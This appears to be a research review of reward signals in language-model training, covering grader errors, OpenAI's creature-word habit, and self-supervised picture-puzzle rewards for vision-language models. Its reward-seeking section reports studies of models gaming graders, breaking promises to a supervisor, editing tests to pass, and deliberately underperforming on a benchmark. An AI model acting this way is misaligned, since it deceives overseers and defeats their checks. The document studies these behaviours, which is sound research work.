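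Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by category before training, using answers that the untrained policy gives consistently. The count needs no labels and, like the audit that Lyu and colleagues used to predict which loophole a policy exploits first, takes little compute. But it predicted only moderately well which categories Llama would refuse at the strict setting, and hardly at all at the milder one, so developers would also need to break down refusals by category after training.

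### The policy's own vote

If little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a policy might do almost as well by grading itself. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the reference. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

The table compares this vote with other graders on PopQA. The untrained models scored 65.3 (Qwen) and 80.7 (Llama).

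| Grader | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Known former-state capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen judge with reference answers | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0%, 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9%, 11% |
| Qwen judge, 50% probability threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |

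Across both models and all three datasets, the vote averaged 0.2 points below the answer key (95% interval, 1.1 below to 0.7 above). None of the vote's 18 runs collapsed into constant refusal. Better-informed graders still did better. On average, Sonnet was 2.0 points ahead of the vote, and the judge with reference answers was 3.1 points ahead.

The vote failed where the policy was overconfident. On the TriviaQA dataset, Qwen's answers were right only 47% of the time when 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, so the vote rewarded guesses that a correct grader would have discouraged. Qwen scored 3.4 points lower there when trained with the vote than with the answer key, and requiring 27 matching samples closed the gap. The method still needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold. A vote that is too strict also makes the model refuse questions it could answer. When all 32 samples had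 to agree, Llama refused 59% of the questions about former-state capitals.

These results come from small models, short factual questions and one training recipe. The recipe's KL penalty kept policies close to their starting point, and without it, 22–94% of their answers to new questions changed. In two of the Llama runs without the penalty, training with a lenient judge cut accuracy by about half, so the finding that errors on single answers don't spread may not hold when training is less constrained. Three smaller models showed the same pattern, but their blind spots spread less. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect in judgments of harmless and harmful requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so there was no such pattern to train on. It is still unknown whether entire topics can disappear from a chatbot's longer answers in this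 way.

### Goblins

The form of an answer can spread to new questions as easily as a habit of refusing. When Yue and Vance used a grader that accepted long wrong answers, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A change in form can even help, as when Llama, trained under the OLMo judge, began answering one dataset's questions in full sentences and corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes among the questions it answered.

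OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit of using creatures as metaphors spread in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit was obvious by GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality supplied only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The personality's instructions could explain some of that, but OpenAI also found that the training reward meant to encourage the personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

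OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. The two rates could still be far apart. For example, mentions could have doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.04% without them.

The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins could have spread in two ways. Reinforcement learning on Nerdy answers may have changed the model's general style directly. OpenAI also reused model-written answers as examples for supervised training, so later models could copy the habit without being rewarded for Nerdy answers. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned these creatures in GPT-5.5's training data, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins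 more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage creature words.

There is good evidence that the reward started the habit, but OpenAI published no experiment that separates the two ways it could have spread. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or a model produced the reward. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, raises the same question and notes that absolute rates are missing. The episode is therefore evidence about how a reward's bias spreads, but not about whether human labels or AI judges are more likely to cause the problem.

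### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A policy could also learn something much more general, which is to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It differs from reward hacking, which doesn't require any concept of a grader. For example, a policy can learn to skip difficult software tests without one. A reward-seeking policy may also behave well, as long as it believes that good behaviour will be rewarded.

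Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that follows the grader then behaves just like one that follows the developer. Stating a different grader preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to tell them apart, because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented articles, memos and papers that described what different parties preferred.

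They made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Neither set showed a model acting on them. The measure is a subtraction:

grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

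If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The team repeated the comparison with two other choices of coding style, and with users or a fictional European law in place of the leadership.

They applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Those gaps should have grown too if the only cause were that later versions absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

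The team then tested the model's honesty. The model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
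|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Promise-breaking fell sharply when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who cared more about finishing the task. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

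Each rate comes from a single round of document training. When the researchers repeated one coding-style setting five times on a smaller model, the results varied by 4 to 6 points. That is much smaller than the late version's 78-point gap, but the repeats used an earlier recipe and largely overlapping documents, so they probably understate the variation.

The evidence most closely tied to grader errors comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to pass by editing the tests. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to exploit one flaw in a grader had apparently made the models more responsive to a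 grader's unrelated preferences.

### How far to trust the measurement

The document training could itself change how a model behaves. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the team notes that such training might undo earlier training, and that they never broadly compared models before and after it. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from the documents. In one trial, the researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that they had already erased them, and deliberately scored badly to match.

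Some models could state the invented preferences when asked but did not mention them while working on a task. A small gap may therefore mean that a model did not use the documents, rather than that graders' preferences have no effect on its behavior.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to favour users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers plausibly blame weak training of that version, and the method did detect a shift towards users compared with the original model. Even so, the method has been checked against only a few known cases.

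The o3 results also come from one training run and do not describe the released model. In the comments on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader expected safety training to make models favour OpenAI's leadership more, and pointed out that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader despite its safety training. A member of the team told another reader that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the information was false.

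The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may treat approval as the goal, or it may seek approval now to protect some later aim, which would be more worrying. The team thinks the first is more likely in current models. They propose testing this by changing what models believe about the grader's power over their long-term goals, since only a model with a later aim should respond to that change.

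## How does a self-supervised task become a reward?

People, AI judges and even answer keys all passed mistakes on to the policies they graded. A self-supervised task removes one source of those mistakes, because its answer comes with the data. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SSL4RL*, turned this idea into a recipe for vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text:

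1. A corruption function alters an input, such as a photograph, and records a target, which is the fact about the alteration that the policy has to work out.
2. The policy gets the altered input and a written question. It reasons in words and then gives a final answer in a fixed format.
3. A program compares the final answer with the target.

In symbols, the corruption function c turns an input x into a pair, c(x) = (x̃, y), where x̃ is the altered input and y is the target. If the policy's final answer is ŷ, then:

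reward = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise

From there, GRPO works as it does with any verifiable reward. Guo and colleagues sampled five answers per question and mainly trained two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They applied the method to graphs (networks of linked items) as well as pictures, by hiding an item's description or asking whether two items are linked.

### Four tasks made from pictures

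| Task | What the program does | What the policy sees | What it must answer | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | The original and the turned copy | The angle | 1 in 4 |
| Jigsaw | Cuts a picture into a 2×2 grid and shuffles the pieces | The pieces, as separate images | The order that restores the picture | 1 in 24 |
| Patch position | Cuts out one quarter of a picture and may alter its colours | The whole picture and the patch | Where the patch came from | 1 in 4 |
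| Contrastive | Makes two altered views, from one picture or from two | Both views | "Positive" if they share a source, otherwise "negative" | 1 in 2 |

Rotation is easier in *SSL4RL* than in the version that Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis introduced in 2018. Their network saw only the turned picture, so it had to learn which way up things normally are. The *SSL4RL* prompt also includes the original, so the policy can compare the two and find the angle without expecting, for example, people to be upright. Guo and colleagues suggest that rotation is useful because turned pictures violate such expectations, and they may be right, but the task doesn't require them.

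The jigsaw prompt has a different problem, which is that its published nine-piece example can be read as asking either which piece goes in each place or which place each piece goes in. For more than 99% of nine-piece arrangements, the two readings have different answers, and only one earns the reward. Early in training, the policy may therefore partly be learning which reading the program uses.

In the contrastive task, the program can crop, flip or blur a picture, shift its colours or turn it grey. It originally applied each change with a probability of only 20%. If the five changes are independent, about a third of the views are unchanged, and the two views are identical in about 11% of pairs made from the same picture. Unsurprisingly, the policy soon earned the full reward on almost every question.

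### Restoring a hidden patch

In each of the four tasks above, the policy picks from a fixed set of answers. None of them involves filling in a missing part of a picture, although the original abstract of *SSL4RL* gives "reconstructing masked patches" as an example of a self-supervised task, and its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, mentions "patch reconstruction".

One practical reason for this is that these policies write text and can't draw the missing patch. Even if they could, the program would need a rule for how closely a drawing must match the original, and many different drawings might look right. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats putting shuffled pieces in order as a simpler form of reconstruction, since it requires neither an image generator nor accurate pixels.

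Another solution, which Guo and colleagues tried in a later experiment with the larger model, is to make restoration a multiple-choice question. The program copied four patches from a picture and blanked out one of them in the picture, and the policy had to choose which of the four was missing. Because the other three were still visible, the policy could answer by elimination, without working out what belonged in the gap.

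Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-R1*, instead hid half of the picture's area and offered the missing region alongside three random ones. Random regions may be easy to rule out by colour alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-SSRL*, made the wrong options harder to reject by deriving them from the right one:

- the same patch turned by 90 degrees
- the middle of the patch, enlarged
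- a wider crop around the patch, shrunk to the same size

All four options now show similar content, so the policy has to check orientation and scale. The wrong options largely determine what skill the reward trains. *PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) also uses options that are easy to confuse and, like *Spatial-SSRL*, scores a choice as simply right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues describe the answers to their 81,053 questions as 100% accurate, which is true in the sense that the program always records which patch it removed. But a patch of clear blue sky, like the round plate photographed from above, looks the same when turned, and the program still accepts only one version as correct.

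The same idea works for words. *MMRPT* (2025) hides parts of a text that the policy must restore from the accompanying image.

### When do five answers teach nothing?

Suppose the policy guesses among the four angles, so each answer has a 25% chance of being right. In a group of five answers:

- the chance that all are wrong is 0.75⁵, or 23.7%
- the chance that all are right is 0.25⁵, or 0.1%

In about 24% of groups, then, all five rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing about the picture. It can still learn from the other groups, even if it starts by guessing. The most common result is one right answer out of five, which gets an advantage of +2, while each wrong answer gets −0.5.

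Once the policy is right 98% of the time, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. In a batch of 512 questions, the size Guo and colleagues used, about 390 would be informative at the start of training but only about 49 at 98% accuracy.

| Answers that are right | Groups of five that all score alike | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 81% | Guessing at a four-piece jigsaw |
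| 25% | 24% | Guessing at rotation |
| 50% | 6% | Guessing at the contrastive task |
| 80% | 33% | Rotation partly learned |
| 98% | 90% | Rotation almost solved |

These percentages are minimums, because they assume that every picture is equally hard. If the policy always solved a quarter of the pictures and never solved the rest, it would also be right 25% of the time, but all the answers within each group would get the same score.

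A policy's accuracy can cover most of this range in one training run. Xie and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 18.6% of rotation questions correctly before training and 99.7% afterwards. The first score is below chance, which can happen when answers are unreadable or the model confuses clockwise with counter-clockwise. They sampled 16 answers per question, which reduces the share of uninformative groups to 1% at chance and 72% at 98% accuracy. At 99.7% accuracy, about 95% of groups of 16 would still be entirely right. Choosing the missing region was harder, and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 74.1%, leaving more to learn.

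A developer can make the task harder as the policy improves, but a harder task can waste more questions early in training. Offering eight angles instead of four lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 12.5% and raises the share of uninformative groups from 24% to 51%.

Having enough mixed groups doesn't guarantee that the policy learns something useful for other tasks. Guo and colleagues found that a harder contrastive task improved transfer, while harder rotation and jigsaw tasks reduced it. Xie and colleagues also got worse results with eight rotation angles. Their model trained on four angles scored 49.8% when tested on eight, almost exactly the 50% it would score if it got only the four familiar angles right. This suggests that it hadn't learned to measure rotation in general.

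### Adjusting the reward and the weights

Partial credit can provide a signal on a very hard task. A nine-piece jigsaw has 362,880 possible arrangements. If only the exact order earned a reward, a policy guessing at random would find it in about one of every 73,000 groups of five guesses. Jeddi and colleagues instead reward the share of pieces in the right place. Five random arrangements would then all get the same score only about 1.4% of the time.

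Wu and colleagues also give partial credit but multiply it by 0.2, so placing seven of nine pieces correctly earns 0.16, while a perfect answer earns 1. They give nothing for an impossible order, such as the same number nine times, which would otherwise always earn credit for one piece. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels the effect of the 0.2 unless the group contains a perfect answer.

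Another option is to give some questions more weight. Jeddi and colleagues multiply each group's contribution to training by:

weight = 4 × d × (1 − d) × √v

Here d is the group's average reward, and v measures how varied its answers are, from 0 to 1. The d term is largest when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong. The weight also rises with v. For example, if two of eight answers to a rotation question are right, the weight is 0.48 when the other six all give the same wrong angle and 0.75 when they are spread evenly over the three wrong angles.

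Both groups in this example have two rewards of 1 and six of 0, so their advantages are identical, although the team argues that repeated answers shrink the advantages. A better argument for the variety term is that it reduces the influence of questions on which the policy keeps making the same wrong guess.

Most of these systems also reward the required format, which slightly changes which groups are uninformative. Liu and colleagues give 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the format. If all five answers are wrong and one also breaks the format, four receive 0.1 and one receives 0. GRPO then gives the badly formatted answer an advantage of −2 and the others +0.5. These are the same advantages as if one answer were wrong and four were right, but the policy learns only about formatting.

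### How this differs from pretraining on the same tasks

Computer vision researchers used rotation and jigsaw tasks for pretraining long before anyone used them as rewards. In pretraining, a network typically starts with random parameters and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training then reduces a loss, often minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. The loss therefore depends on the right answer for every picture, even when the network assigns that answer a very low probability.

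With a reward, the policy learns only from answers it samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, the loss in pretraining is 6.9, which leads to a large correction. In reinforcement learning, if the policy samples answers in groups of five, only about one group in 200 would contain the right answer.

The policy must therefore be able to succeed occasionally before this training begins. Wu and colleagues use jigsaws after pretraining because a model must already understand images to some extent to solve them. In *Spatial-SSRL*, Liu and colleagues found that on the more complex tasks, such as judging positions from an object's point of view, the untrained model gave a validly formatted answer less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 5%, 77% of groups of five answers would contain no valid one. Early attempts at reinforcement learning were unstable, so they first trained the model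 on about 3,600 examples with ordinary supervised learning.

Such a warm-up can also make later reinforcement learning less effective, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found with jigsaws in *Jigsaw-R1*. Their models learned the format quickly without it, so they had less to gain from it.

Another difference is that these policies write out an explanation before answering, whereas a network in pretraining usually outputs only its prediction. When the final answer is right, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the explanation, which the program never checks. In *Jigsaw-R1*, as one model's answers became more accurate, GPT-4.1 judged its reasoning to be less consistent with them. Another model's reasoning often shrank to little more than the answer. Jeddi and colleagues, using a different AI judge, saw consistency rise early in training and then fall while the jigsaw reward kept rising.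 A correct angle or order is therefore weak evidence that the policy reached it in the way it describes.

Pretraining also differs in purpose, since it uses the puzzles to build a network's basic ability to represent images. Reinforcement learning starts with a vision-language model that can already describe a photograph and aims to make it use visual detail more carefully. A task's record in pretraining is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward. Guo and colleagues note that contrastive tasks dominate pretraining but helped little as a reward in their original form, while the patch-position task, which researchers often considered too trivial for pretraining, was among the most useful.

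Wang and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same jigsaw task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer directly, without written reasoning, and tested it on four sets of other visual questions. Its average score was 69.6% before training, 69.5% after supervised training on the correct answers and 73.2% after reinforcement learning. With written reasoning, the scores were 57.6%, 57.8% and 60.9%. This is a small comparison on one model, but in both settings only reinforcement learning raised the scores substantially. The model also did better answering directly before any jigsaw training than with written reasoning afterwards.

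## How much do self-supervised rewards improve vision-language models?

Published gains range from almost nothing to more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. The largest gains mostly come from comparisons in which the untrained model scored unusually low. When the starting score is higher, average scores usually rise by less than 5 points. All of these results come from small models (2 to 8 billion parameters).

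### The SSL4RL results

Guo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on each of their four picture tasks in turn, with the same GRPO settings. They tested it on MMBench, which has over 3,000 multiple-choice questions covering 20 visual skills, and on 14,232 image questions from SEED-Bench. They also had it choose the right label from 200 options for ImageNet photographs.

| Training reward | MMBench | SEED-Bench | ImageNet, 200 options |
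|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.99% | 60.83% | 57.10% |
| Rotation | 80.38% | 69.10% | 58.48% |
| Patch position | 80.08% | 69.77% | 67.14% |
| Jigsaw | 77.82% | 67.67% | 60.80% |
| Contrastive | 69.27% | 61.90% | 61.78% |

Training on the standard contrastive task lowered the model's MMBench score by almost 4 points but raised its ImageNet score by almost 5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet score rose because the task teaches the model to recognise an object despite changes in colour or cropping, which is close to what ImageNet requires. That is plausible, but the training did not make the model better at handling such changes on MMBench. When the team blurred, flipped and recoloured the test pictures, the contrastive model scored 59.9%, compared with 66.8% for the untrained model and 72.1% for the model trained on rotation.

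The ImageNet result has the clearest separation between training and test data, with 100,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Patch-position training raised accuracy by 10 points. When the model had to name the object without being given options, it raised accuracy by only about 4 points, from 24.9% to 28.8%.

To see how much better true labels would do, the team trained the same model on the correct answers to 60% of the MMBench questions and tested it on the other 40%. It scored 84.93%, compared with 81.35% for the model trained on rotation and 72.63% for the untrained one. The gain from rotation was therefore 71% as large as the gain from true labels. On SEED-Bench, the gain from patch position was 70% as large as the gain from true labels.

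The method also worked on graphs. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to restore hidden descriptions raised its average over six graph datasets from 30.1% to 43.9%. On Cora, where the model classifies research papers, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 55.8%.

The gains were smaller and varied less between tasks with a different base model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its MMBench score rose from 78.3% to between 80.8% and 81.4%, depending on the task. The contrastive task, which harmed the Qwen model, improved Gemma's score, so contrastive rewards do not harm every model.

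### Larger models, harder tasks and mixed rewards

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best gain on MMBench shrank to 1.36 points (86.37% to 87.73%). The best gain on SEED-Bench was 0.86 points. Guo and colleagues think the four tasks were too easy to teach the larger model much.

They tested this by cutting the jigsaws into 9, 16 and 25 pieces. The published averages for these versions, 85.7% to 86.2%, are plain averages of the 20 skills. By the same measure, the untrained model scores 84.7% and the model trained on four-piece jigsaws scores 86.1%, so the harder jigsaws kept most or all of the small gain but didn't add to it. The untrained model's 86.37% is not a plain average, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

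The graph results also need correcting. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's six scores average 49.49%, but the paper reports the average as 57.73%, which would mean that every reward made the model worse. Measured against the correct average, the best reward, for predicting whether two items are linked, raised the model's score by about 1.4 points. That reward had raised the smaller model's accuracy on one knowledge graph by 20 points, but it lowered the larger model's accuracy on the same graph by 9 points.

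Making the tasks harder for the 3-billion-parameter model had mixed effects on MMBench:

| Task | Original version | Harder version | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 69.27% | 77.89% | Stronger and more frequent alterations |
| Patch position | 80.08% | 81.03% | 9 possible positions instead of 4 |
| Rotation | 80.38% | 79.16% | 8 angles instead of 4 |
| Jigsaw | 77.82% | 75.12% | 9 pieces instead of 4 |

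Guo and colleagues conclude that a task should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. This fits the table, but it is difficult to apply when choosing tasks, because a developer finds out which ones were too hard only after training on them.

Combining all four rewards gave 78.77%, which is worse than rotation or patch position alone. The team suggests that the tasks conflict, or that simple averaging dilutes the most useful reward. More data did help, with the MMBench score rising from 80.1% to 81.4% and then 82.4% as the patch-position training set grew from about 4,000 samples to 18,000 and then 118,000.

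### Were the test pictures in the training set?

The training and test data probably overlap in Guo and colleagues' main results. They trained on about 4,000 samples from MMBench and report scores on its English development set, without describing any separation between training and test data. Their 18,000-sample training set adds roughly 14,000 samples from SEED-Bench, close to the 14,232 questions in the SEED-Bench test. Xie and colleagues also describe *SSL4RL* as training separately for each downstream task.

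This is less serious than training on the test answers, because a rotation reward needs only the picture. But a model could still adapt to the kinds of pictures in the test, or to those particular pictures, which is an advantage a developer would not normally have.

The overlap also affects the comparison with true labels. The paper mentions the 60/40 split only when describing the model trained on those labels. If the team did not retrain the rotation model on the same 60%, that model had already trained on the test pictures, while the other had not. The 71% figure may therefore make self-supervision look better than it is.

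An experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained models on two-piece jigsaws, suggests that seeing the test pictures doesn't help much. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on spatial questions about computer-generated rooms, from a dataset called SAT:

| Pictures used for the jigsaws | Accuracy on SAT |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.50% |
| Ordinary photographs | 65.65% |
| SAT training pictures | 67.00% |
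| SAT training and test pictures | 67.40% |

Using the right kind of picture added 1.35 points, and including the test pictures added another 0.4, or eight questions out of 2,000. This is one small experiment with a different puzzle, but the result makes it unlikely that overlap explains most of a 7-point gain.

### How low was the starting score?

The starting score is a bigger problem. Several teams have tested the same untrained 3-billion-parameter model on the same benchmarks, and most of their scores are much higher than the starting scores *SSL4RL* reports. The middle column below gives the best result from any of Guo and colleagues' four rewards.

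| Benchmark | Untrained, Guo and colleagues | Best after training, Guo and colleagues | Untrained, another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 72.99% | 80.38% | 77.15% (Xie and colleagues) |
| V* (details in large pictures) | 59.16% | 68.06% | 76.44% (Xie and colleagues) |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 32.41% | 38.19% | 42.68% (Xie and colleagues) |
| RealWorldQA | 52.67% | 62.22% | 65.23% (Liu and colleagues) |
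| BLINK | 42.13% | 48.18% | 48.97% (Liu and colleagues) |

On four of the five benchmarks, the model that Liu and colleagues tested without further training scored higher than the best model that Guo and colleagues had trained. Both teams used the same evaluation toolkit, VLMEvalKit, so differences in software don't easily explain the result. Prompts, image resolution and the method of extracting answers could all matter.

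Changing the prompt alone can make a difference of this size. In Wang and colleagues' tests, requiring the untrained 3-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before answering lowered its average score by 12 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 80.0% to 65.6%. If the *SSL4RL* prompts required reasoning, part of the gain could come from the model learning to reason without making its answers worse, or just to format them so that the program could read them. Guo and colleagues do not report scores both with and without reasoning, so the cause remains uncertain.

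Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 38% on MMBench questions about social relations, such as how the people in a picture are connected. After training, it scored between 81% and 88% under all four rewards. Even the contrastive task, which made the model worse at most other skills, more than doubled its score. Rotation, jigsaws and matching views have little in common with recognising a family, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% without this training, so the smaller model probably had some trouble answering these questions that almost any further training would fix. This one skill accounts for 2.5 of the 8.4 points that rotation added to the plain average of the 20 skills.

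Guo and colleagues also tested patch-position training on a separate benchmark of 3,000 pictures with ten kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow, each at five levels of severity. The training raised accuracy by an average of only 0.6 points at the mildest level and 2.5 points at the most severe, so it seems to have helped more when pictures were hard to see.

When Xie and colleagues trained the same model on rotation with ordinary photographs, its MMBench score rose from 77.15% to 78.52%, a gain of 1.37 points instead of 7.39. The two trained models' scores are less than 2 points apart, so roughly two thirds of the difference between the gains comes from a difference in the untrained model's starting score.

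Untrained scores in *SSL4RL* are not always low. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MMBench, *SSL4RL* reports 86.4%, while Wu and colleagues report 83.3%. On BLINK, however, its untrained score for this model is low, as it was for the smaller one. Training on a harder contrastive task, in which the model picks an altered view of a picture from among close look-alikes, raised the score from 45.5% to 52.2%, but Liu and colleagues measured 55.9% for the same model without any training.

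The improvement is still real for someone using the model with Guo and colleagues' prompts. But if a different prompt gives the same benefit, it does so with much less compute than reinforcement learning. The 7.39-point gain is best read as an upper estimate of what the model learned about pictures from the rotation reward.

### Better captions, according to GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues also tested whether these rewards help with tasks that have no single right answer. They used CapArena, in which GPT-4o compares two captions of a picture, with a human-written caption for reference. The opposing captions came from GPT-4o itself, CogVLM-19B and MiniCPM-8B. A caption earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the team rescaled the totals.

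Training with the contrastive reward, which had lowered the MMBench score, raised the average from 48.31 for the untrained model to 56.45. Patch position, one of the two best rewards on MMBench, raised it only to 51.04. Because the scores are rescaled, the 8-point gain does not mean that the model won 8 percentage points more of its comparisons.

GPT-4o may favour its own captions, but it would do so both before and after training, so this bias alone would not produce a gain. Length is also an unlikely explanation, since the average caption grew only from 90 to 93. A more serious concern is that the judge may have rewarded details that sounded specific but were wrong. One caption that the team presents as an improvement describes a tennis scoreboard showing "1 0 0" and adds that one player has won all three sets, which the numbers don't support. The result is therefore reasonable evidence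 that GPT-4o liked the captions more, but weaker evidence that they were more accurate.

### Five other sets of results

Other teams' experiments better show the usual gain, because most of them compared the trained model with a stronger untrained one. Four teams (Wang, Wu, Liu and Xie, each with colleagues) trained on pictures, using either jigsaws or sets of five different puzzles. He, Qu and colleagues trained on videos in *VideoSSR*. Their program altered a stretch of a video for the policy to find, drew shapes over some of the frames for it to count, or shuffled the clips for it to put back in order.

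The averages below cover different benchmarks, so the gains are more comparable than the scores.

| Team | Puzzles | Model | Average before and after | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two-piece jigsaws | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.6% → 73.2% | Supervised training on the same puzzles; answers with and without reasoning |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% → 80.1% | Answers with and without reasoning |
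| Wu and colleagues | Nine-piece jigsaws | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9% → 62.1% | Supervised training on the same puzzles; direct answers from both models |
| Liu and colleagues | Five spatial puzzles | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.9% → 50.5% | Untrained model tested with and without reasoning |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7% → 56.6% | The same |
| | | Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.1% → 61.4% | The same |
| Xie and colleagues | Five picture puzzles | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.9% → 58.3% | Each puzzle tested separately; comparison with jigsaws alone |
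| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9% → 62.8% | Comparison with jigsaws alone |
| He and colleagues | Three video puzzles | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1% → 59.4% | Tests with 32, 48 and 64 frames per video |

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues' row for the 7-billion-parameter model would show a gain of 6.4 points if it used scores with written reasoning, which rose from an average of 65.6% to 72.0%. But the trained model's reasoned answers scored 8 points lower than the untrained model's direct answers. For their larger Qwen2.5-VL model, Liu and colleagues compared the trained model's reasoned answers with the untrained model's direct answers, a harder baseline than its reasoned ones. The gain was 3.9 points, and it would have been 7.0 against the untrained model's reasoned answers.

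A few benchmarks can also account for most of an average gain. He et al. report an average gain of more than 5% over 17 benchmarks. The table's average covers the eight benchmarks that ask general questions about short or long videos, with 48 frames per video. Scores rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on seven of these and by 10.6 points on the eighth, VinoGround.

### Gains are largest close to the puzzle

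The biggest improvements tend to come on tests that resemble the training task. The model from He and colleagues improved on VinoGround, which tests whether a model can follow how events unfold over time. It also gained 14 points on QVHighlights, where it has to locate particular moments in a video, much as it had to locate the altered stretch in training.

Wu and colleagues found the same in a separate experiment in which the policy ordered marked points in a picture by distance. Accuracy on DA-2K, a test of which point is closer, rose from 54% to 72%. On 3DSRBench, a broader test of spatial reasoning, it rose by less than one percentage point.

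A puzzle can also improve one skill at the expense of another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training a 7-billion-parameter model only to order picture regions by distance raised its accuracy on questions about height from 52.6% to 63.5% but lowered its accuracy on mazes from 35.1% to 28.7%. Training on flipped patches raised the maze score to 43.6% but the height score by only 4 points.

He and colleagues also tested a model trained to reorder video clips. It restored the order of 12.7% of shuffled videos, compared with 0.3% for the Qwen model of the same size. However, it scored 2.1% on finding altered stretches, compared with 8.1% for the Qwen model.

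Less similar tasks usually improve too, but by less. After Liu and colleagues' spatial training, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points on four general picture benchmarks, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6. Wu and colleagues also applied jigsaws to ThinkLite-VL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its score on the visual maths test MathVision rose from 30.9% to 35.2%, while its scores on two other maths tests hardly changed. Xie and colleagues saw a similar result with their five puzzles.

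### How well do the gains hold up?

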